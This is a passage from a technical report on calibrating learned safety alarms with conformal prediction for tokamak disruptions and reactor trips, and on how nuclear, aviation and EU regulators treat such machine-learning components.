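The table counts runs, not individual readings, because readings within a run are closely related. Arranz's *ITER RTF Disruption Predictor* reports a test in which a predictor written for ITER's real-time software made 911,200 predictions in four hours. The predictions came from eight JET shots replayed 200 times. This is a good test of speed, but it would count as eight runs for setting a threshold.

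Koshizuka and Yaguchi's thresholds show the effect of a small sample. They reserved 10 percent of the shots for calibration, which gives at most about 740 safe shots for DIII-D. A 1 percent alarm rate then depends on about seven shots, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 percent. When they redrew the calibration shots at random and kept the models fixed, the average DIII-D alarm score ranged from 0.288 to 0.526.

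As with the flux shapes in the CANDU analysis, the average rate can be good even when the rate for one group, such as shots at high density, is bad. The engineer can calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs its own 99 or 299 runs. Hulsman notes that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without further assumptions.

### The shortage of dangerous runs

The same calculation applies to missed alarms. The engineer records the highest score before the deadline in each run that ended in a disruption, then sets the threshold just below the lowest of these scores. With 59 such runs, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the alarm will miss at most 5 percent of future disruptions. With 299 runs, the maximum miss rate at the same confidence falls to 1 percent.

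Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this approach for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. They point out that catching 30 of 30 dangerous cases does not show that a fixed alarm misses fewer than 5 percent. An alarm that misses exactly 5 percent would pass this test 21 percent of the time. They can still promise a miss rate below 5 percent with 30 cases because the promised rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a threshold just below the lowest of 30 scores misses 1 case in 31 on average.

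A guarantee that holds on average may satisfy a driver who will face at most one collision. Luo and colleagues concede that it means less to a company with a large fleet, because misses could cluster. The same applies to a power company that installs one model at several plants. If the calibration set happened to be unrepresentative, every plant has the same bad threshold.

Nearly all of a power plant's runs are safe, so an operator can tightly bound the rate of false trips and update the bound every year. Dangerous runs are rare because plants are designed to avoid them. DisruptionBench contains 1,244 disruptions from DIII-D and 4,508 from EAST, because those machines can survive them. A tokamak that disrupts in 1 percent of its shots would need about 29,900 shots to collect 299 disruptions, and ITER can tolerate only a few unmitigated ones. A fission plant would need thousands of real accidents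 to support the failure rates that regulators usually expect.

The bounds on false and missed trips may also require different thresholds. Suppose the highest of 59 safe scores is 0.6 and the lowest of 59 dangerous scores is 0.4. Keeping false trips within 5 percent takes a threshold above 0.6, and keeping missed trips within 5 percent takes one below 0.4, so no threshold does both. Conformal prediction can't separate safe cases from dangerous ones if the model's scores don't separate them. Luo and colleagues found that a lower-quality danger score left the miss rate within its bound but raised the false alarm rate.

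A learned alarm can be added to a plant's conventional trips so that either can shut the plant down and neither can block the other. If the learned alarm misses an accident, the conventional trips still protect the plant as well as before. The operator then has to show only that the new alarm won't cause too many needless shutdowns, which is the easier bound to establish. That argument no longer holds if the operator later cites the learned alarm as a reason to relax a conventional setpoint, because the plant then depends on the alarm's miss rate. The argument is also of little use for disruptions that no conventional trip can detect.

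### Borrowed and simulated disruptions

ITER plans to cause some disruptions deliberately, starting at low current, where they do little harm. According to Jachmich and colleagues, reducing the heat load becomes mandatory above 11 million amperes, and controlling the electromagnetic forces may be necessary from 8.4 million. ITER will raise the current in steps and reassess the loads at each step. Changing the wall from beryllium to tungsten has relaxed some of the heat limits, which leaves more room for these tests.

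These shots could calibrate an alarm for low currents. At 15 million amperes, disruptions may come with less warning or different signs, so low-current disruptions aren't exchangeable with the high-current ones that matter. The operator has to argue from physics that scores at one current predict scores at the next. Raising the current in small steps makes that argument easier, but the operator still has to make it.

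Simulation could supply any number of disruptions at full current, but the 299 runs would then bound the miss rate only for simulated disruptions. Suppose the alarm misses every disruption whose cause the simulation leaves out, and 1 percent of the rest. If the omitted causes account for 5 percent of real disruptions, the true miss rate is about 6 percent. Running more simulations would not reveal the omission, just as with an accident code that omits a phenomenon. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues say that predicting disruptions from first principles is extremely challenging because a model has to cover a vast range of scales and many possible causes.

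Luo and colleagues use a simulator more safely. It predicts what will happen next in a real situation, and they turn that prediction into the danger score. The calibration cases are still real, so a bad simulator causes extra false alarms but doesn't break the bound on missed alarms. A plant could use a physics code in the same way, but it would again be difficult to get enough real dangerous cases for calibration.

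### When conditions change

Setting a threshold by rank protects against an oddly shaped error distribution, but not against a later change in that distribution. If safe scores follow a bell curve and 1 percent of them exceed the threshold, an upward shift of one standard deviation raises the false alarm rate to about 9 percent. If dangerous scores follow a bell curve too, the same shift downward would raise a 1 percent miss rate to about 9 percent. Replacing a tokamak's wall, as JET did, could plausibly cause either shift.

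Hulsman lists several extensions of conformal prediction for changed conditions. In one of them, the engineer gives more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safe runs were at high density, and the plant now spends half its time there. Each high-density run gets a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53, so that each group counts for half. This restores the correct balance, but the weighted set carries only about as much information as 190 ordinary runs:

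(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 5,263 = 190

If none of the 1,000 runs was at high density, weighting can't help. The method also assumes that high-density plasmas behave as they did before and have only become more common.

Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold after every run. For a target false alarm rate of 1 percent and a step size s, the threshold rises by 0.99 × s after a false alarm and falls by 0.01 × s after a safe run with no alarm. If false alarms came more often than 1 in 100, the threshold would keep rising until they became rarer. With a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 and s = 0.05, the average false alarm rate over 10,000 safe runs is guaranteed to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, however the plant changes. Over 1,000 safe runs, the guarantee is only to within about 2 percentage points, so a tight guarantee takes many runs.

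Adaptive methods also depend on checking after each run whether the trip decision was right, but once mitigation has ended a shot, nobody can tell whether the plasma would have disrupted. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had this problem with recent JET data, in which the mitigation system had ended many shots long before any disruption. The threshold also moves to a safer value only after a missed trip, so each such correction would require an unmitigated disruption.

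Continual updating works better when the true value can be measured after every prediction. The Ritz Herald's *AI Framework Predicts Hardware Shifts in DIII-D Fusion Tokamak* describes networks that predict how far the tokamak's magnetic coils will move in the next shot. Networks that kept learning from new data cut the prediction error by 80 percent compared with fixed models. An instrument can measure the coils after every shot, whether or not the prediction was right.

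Another defence is a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One common kind compresses the plant's readings into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild the readings from them. It learns to do this well for ordinary operation, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the plant is in a state that wasn't in the training data. The engineer can train the detector and set its threshold by rank using only safe runs.

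*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) applied anomaly detection to disruptions at EAST. The predictor worked from the first shot and adapted as data accumulated. Its alarm came too late in 12.35 percent of cases and too early in 1.76 percent. The researchers report that it could also recognise the signs of a disruption in the late cases, but not soon enough for the gas injection system. They conclude that the injection system needs to react faster.

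That is a useful result for a machine with no history of disruptions, but a miss rate of around 12 percent is far from 1 percent. The bound from safe runs also covers only needless warnings. A dangerous state may not look unusual, and a new but harmless operating mode always will. An operator has to decide in advance what a warning does. It could trip the plant, or it could be a signal to stop relying on the learned alarm and reduce power until engineers have examined the new conditions.

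### A calibration test for a model

Replaying stored runs through a learned alarm is the closest equivalent to calibrating a pressure channel. With the same weights and software, the scores should match the original ones, so any meaningful difference suggests corrupted weights, altered software or faulty hardware. A perfect match doesn't show that the plant still resembles the stored runs, and neither does a frozen network's zero drift.

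The sensors that feed the model still need ordinary calibration, and the data need separate checks. At some point DIII-D switched from recording input power in megawatts to recording it in kilowatts. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues did not correct for this, so the power in older shots appeared very low. In a working alarm, such a change could shift every score even though all the sensors were accurate. Simply checking that each input lies in its normal range would catch a thousandfold error. PACMAN checks its measurements for errors before its models use them.

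Engineers can check whether the plant has changed by comparing new safe runs with the calibration runs. If an alarm's actual false alarm rate is 1 percent, 500 safe runs should produce about five alarms, and 96 percent of such sets should produce between one and nine. This range serves the same purpose as an as-found tolerance, and it has two sides for the same reason. Ten alarms would suggest that the scores have risen, while zero could mean that the model has become less sensitive.

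Counting alarms is a slow check because alarms are rare, and stopping a run may prevent engineers from learning whether the alarm was false. They can learn more from the scores of runs without an alarm. About half of new safe runs should score above the median of the calibration scores. If fewer than 40 or more than 60 out of 100 did, that would be unusual enough to investigate. If a change in the plant pushed 65 percent of safe scores above the old median, this check would detect it about 83 percent of the time with 100 runs. The operator can also run the model for a while without letting it trip the plant, to see how the runs it flags would have ended.

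None of these checks shows whether the model can still detect danger. To test that, the operator needs dangerous runs, such as deliberate disruptions at low current. A few such runs can expose a gross failure but can't confirm a low miss rate. If the alarm catches five out of five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it catches 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

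Engineers should treat a retrained model as a new instrument, even if the training data have barely changed. They can rescore stored safe runs with the new model and set a new threshold within hours, provided the model didn't train on those runs. If they retrain ten times and keep the version that looks best on the calibration runs, the bound no longer holds, as with repeated sets of accident simulations. Koshizuka and Yaguchi avoided this problem by using one group of shots to choose between models, another to set the thresholds and a third for the final test. An operator can easily set aside three groups of safe runs, but would struggle to find enough dangerous runs for even one.

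## What do regulators accept for learned components?

The United States, Britain and Canada have no nuclear rule written specifically for learned alarms in protection systems. Their binding rules were written for conventional equipment. Regulators have published papers explaining their thinking, and standards bodies have published advice that is binding only if a law or licence adopts it. The European Union has a binding AI law that covers some safety equipment, but the duties for that equipment don't start until December 2027.

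### American nuclear rules

A footnote in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, contrasts ordinary trips with autonomous systems, in which training determines both when the system acts and what it does. The NRC grades uses of AI from level 0 (no AI) to level 4 (a machine decides without human intervention), and may apply more scrutiny at higher levels. A learned trip would probably be level 4, because nobody could review its decision in the second or two available. The plan isn't legally binding and is meant to prepare the NRC's staff for applications.

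The agency then had its existing rules reviewed. The October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides by an NRC data scientist, reports potential gaps in 71 guides, or about one in seven. The gaps concern, among other things, periodic testing and software for critical applications, both of which a learned trip would involve. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the review found that the guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need additions.

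Dennis's working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. The four it liked least included new rulemaking, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. In November 2026 the NRC's web page *Super Intelligence*, named after the new official American term for AI, listed a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan as accomplishments, but no guidance for applicants. That newer plan, the NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, is about the agency's own use of AI.

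For now, a learned trip would have to satisfy the rules for any protection system. One of these, 10 CFR 50.62, covers accidents in which the reactor should trip but doesn't. It requires every pressurised-water reactor to have equipment, different in design from the trip system, that stops the turbine and starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Some reactor designs must also have a second, different means of releasing the control rods. An operator that installed a learned trip would still need this backup.

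Under the NRC's policy on digital equipment, an operator normally needs a different means of performing any safety function that a shared software fault could disable. Since 2023, the operator may instead use a risk analysis to justify other measures. For an automatic shutdown that relies on a learned model, that analysis would need some estimate of how often the model fails.

### The joint paper of 2024

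No method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by CNSC, NRC and the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The three agencies also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

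The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. They place "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" in the most demanding of four groups, where a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output. Such a system must either work properly or be surrounded by more robust equipment that limits the harm when it fails. The regulators see no way to quantify the system's reliability, so only the second option is practical at present. They suggest an approach close to runtime assurance, in which conventional equipment restricts the AI's inputs and outputs so that confidence can rest on the whole arrangement rather than on the model.

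The regulators don't rule out a learned trip. They write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI would be "very challenging to justify", but that new methods of verification may change this. They also want engineers to use the simplest technology that does the job. This preference weighs heavily against a learned trip on pressure, where comparing a reading with a stored number is enough, but less heavily when no instrument measures the danger, as with disruptions in a tokamak.

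In one of their examples, an AI system separate from the protection software analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more needless trips. Each one can trip the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. A reviewer who examined only the protection system would miss the cause.

The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two don't have to.

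### British trials and international advice

ONR has looked at specific uses through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and operators work through a realistic proposal and draft a mock safety case without making a licensing decision. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a 2023 pilot that covered structural integrity and a robotic glovebox for handling radioactive material. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the second round, which covered weld inspection and the sorting and measurement of nuclear waste. None of these systems controls or trips a reactor.

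For the welds, a model would examine X-ray images first. A human radiographer would then review every image in which the model found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is to detect at least 90 percent of serious defects with 95 percent confidence, which is already the industry standard. This has the same form as the 95/95 criterion. By the formula used for accident simulations, a model that found 29 defects out of 29 would meet it:

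1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95.3 percent

That is about a thousandth of the 30,000 failure-free demands needed to show that a trip fails no more than once in 10,000. The lower target is tolerable because other layers of protection back up the weld inspection. ONR also notes that the developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects. Such a test can measure how many defects the models find but not how often they reject a sound weld.

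In one of the waste cases, a model picks out certain items, and a gamma detector without AI then checks how radioactive they are. The model currently detects about 80 percent of the items it is meant to find, whereas the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category. In ONR's description, the detector checks only the items the model picks out, so it could correct a wrong identification but not a missed item.

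ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, though it stresses that this isn't a formal position. British law mostly sets goals. Operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but can choose how. ONR thinks this approach accommodates new technology better than detailed rules do.

ONR is more cautious about systems whose failure would be serious. It commissioned research from the consultancy Adelard, including the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). According to ONR's summary, research has so far found no suitable way to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences, but operators could use AI in many applications alongside conventional technology. ONR also now sees signs that the right architecture may make an adequate safety case possible for some systems.

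The IAEA has published an advisory introduction to the subject, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. ONR chairs the work on a second advisory document, on safety and security, which was still in preparation in April 2026.

### Has anyone licensed one?

These regulators' documents contain no example of a learned component licensed to control or trip a power reactor. The closest example for control is the trial at Purdue University's research reactor. In its April 2026 report, ONR found few examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, particularly in safety-related functions. But a learned controller could be in use without a public decision, because 10 CFR 50.59 lets American operators make some changes without prior NRC approval.

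The closest precedent for learned components in protection is a 2000 NRC evaluation of online monitoring, in which a model estimates what each instrument should read. Dennis recommends this and other earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a guide to modern applications. The NRC accepted online monitoring in principle, with conditions, as a reason to calibrate transmitters less often. The model can't trip the reactor or prevent a trip, though it could miss a drifting transmitter.

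The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a more recent exercise in which regulators and operators from several countries worked through a mock safety case for AI with a similar job, detecting anomalies in a plant's live data.

### Functional safety standards

The main international document on AI in automatic safety systems outside the nuclear industry is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024. It relates AI to the family of standards that includes IEC 61511, and sorts uses of AI by their connection to the safety function:

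| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model that checks a trip's sensors for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system, with the same distinction between 1 and 2 | A model that helps engineers write or test trip software |
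| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often a conventional trip has to act |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | A model that forecasts sales |

It also defines three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that are. For Class III, nobody knows an adequate set of methods. A small model with few inputs might be in Class I or II, but a large neural network that decides when to trip a reactor would almost certainly be in Class III today.

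The document is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Those requirements would bind a company only if a law, licence or contract adopted them.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more independent automation for later. That category would probably include a learned system that took control from a pilot, as Auto GCAS does.

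EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model will work on inputs that weren't in its training data. Developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate. They then show that their data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate, and verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

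The numerical targets for the aircraft still apply under this process. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Developers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, so they have to rely on the design of the whole system, as the nuclear regulators also recommend. EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07.

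### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, a binding EU law adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Such a component can be high-risk, and so subject to the Act's stricter duties, in two ways. It can be part of a product, such as certain pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, or it can be used in operating critical infrastructure, which the Act limits to digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Petrol storage isn't on that list, so a learned trip on a tank like the one at Buncefield would be high-risk only if product law covered it.

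It is less clear whether a learned controller counts as a safety component. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems, such as water-pressure monitors, that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A plant needs its controller to function, so the controller may not fit that description.

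The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow human oversight, and achieve and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no minimum. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust but doesn't require a separate conventional trip. Suppliers of systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. A learned trip could therefore comply with the Act and still fall far short of what a nuclear regulator would want.

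These duties were due to start in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

### The positions compared

| Source and status | May a learned component perform the trip? | Must an independent conventional trip remain? | What numerical evidence? |
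|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear regulations (binding) | No rule specifically forbids it | Some functions need a backup of different design | No figure specific to learned components |
| CNSC, ONR and NRC (neither requirement nor guidance) | Possibly, but very hard to justify | More robust equipment should limit the harm from failures | None, because no method exists |
| ONR sandbox (not a formal position) | Not considered | Each use has other layers of protection | For welds, 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence |
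| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (informative) | Possibly, if adequate methods exist | Not in every case | The target in the relevant safety standard |
| EASA's 2024 paper (guidance) | Not covered if it acts without a person | Depends on the aircraft's safety assessment | Existing targets for the aircraft |
| EU AI Act (binding, with duties from 2027 and 2028) | Yes, subject to the Act's duties if high-risk | No | Declared accuracy, with no minimum |

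### Does caution block improvements?

Caution about AI can mean forgoing savings and safety improvements. ONR's report estimates that AI weld inspection could save about £20 million on a typical new nuclear project. The body responsible for decommissioning Britain's old nuclear sites estimates that automatic waste sorting could save more than £400 million and keep people away from hazardous material. The three regulators accept in their joint paper that some failures are worth tolerating, for example if a robot in a glovebox greatly reduces workers' radiation dose and is very unlikely to damage the box.

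Regulators want evidence from real use, but operators can't get it until a regulator lets them use the system. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing some of them as experience accumulates. This could work well for waste sorting, where a model makes many decisions and people can check them. It would help less with a trip, because normal operation provides almost no evidence about whether it would miss an accident.

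The case for caution is therefore strong when a learned trip would replace a conventional one. It is much weaker when an operator only adds a learned trip to the existing ones, because the operator then mainly needs evidence about needless trips, which is easier to collect. The lack of guidance is an obstacle for these added trips, since an operator that could justify one still doesn't know what evidence the NRC would want.
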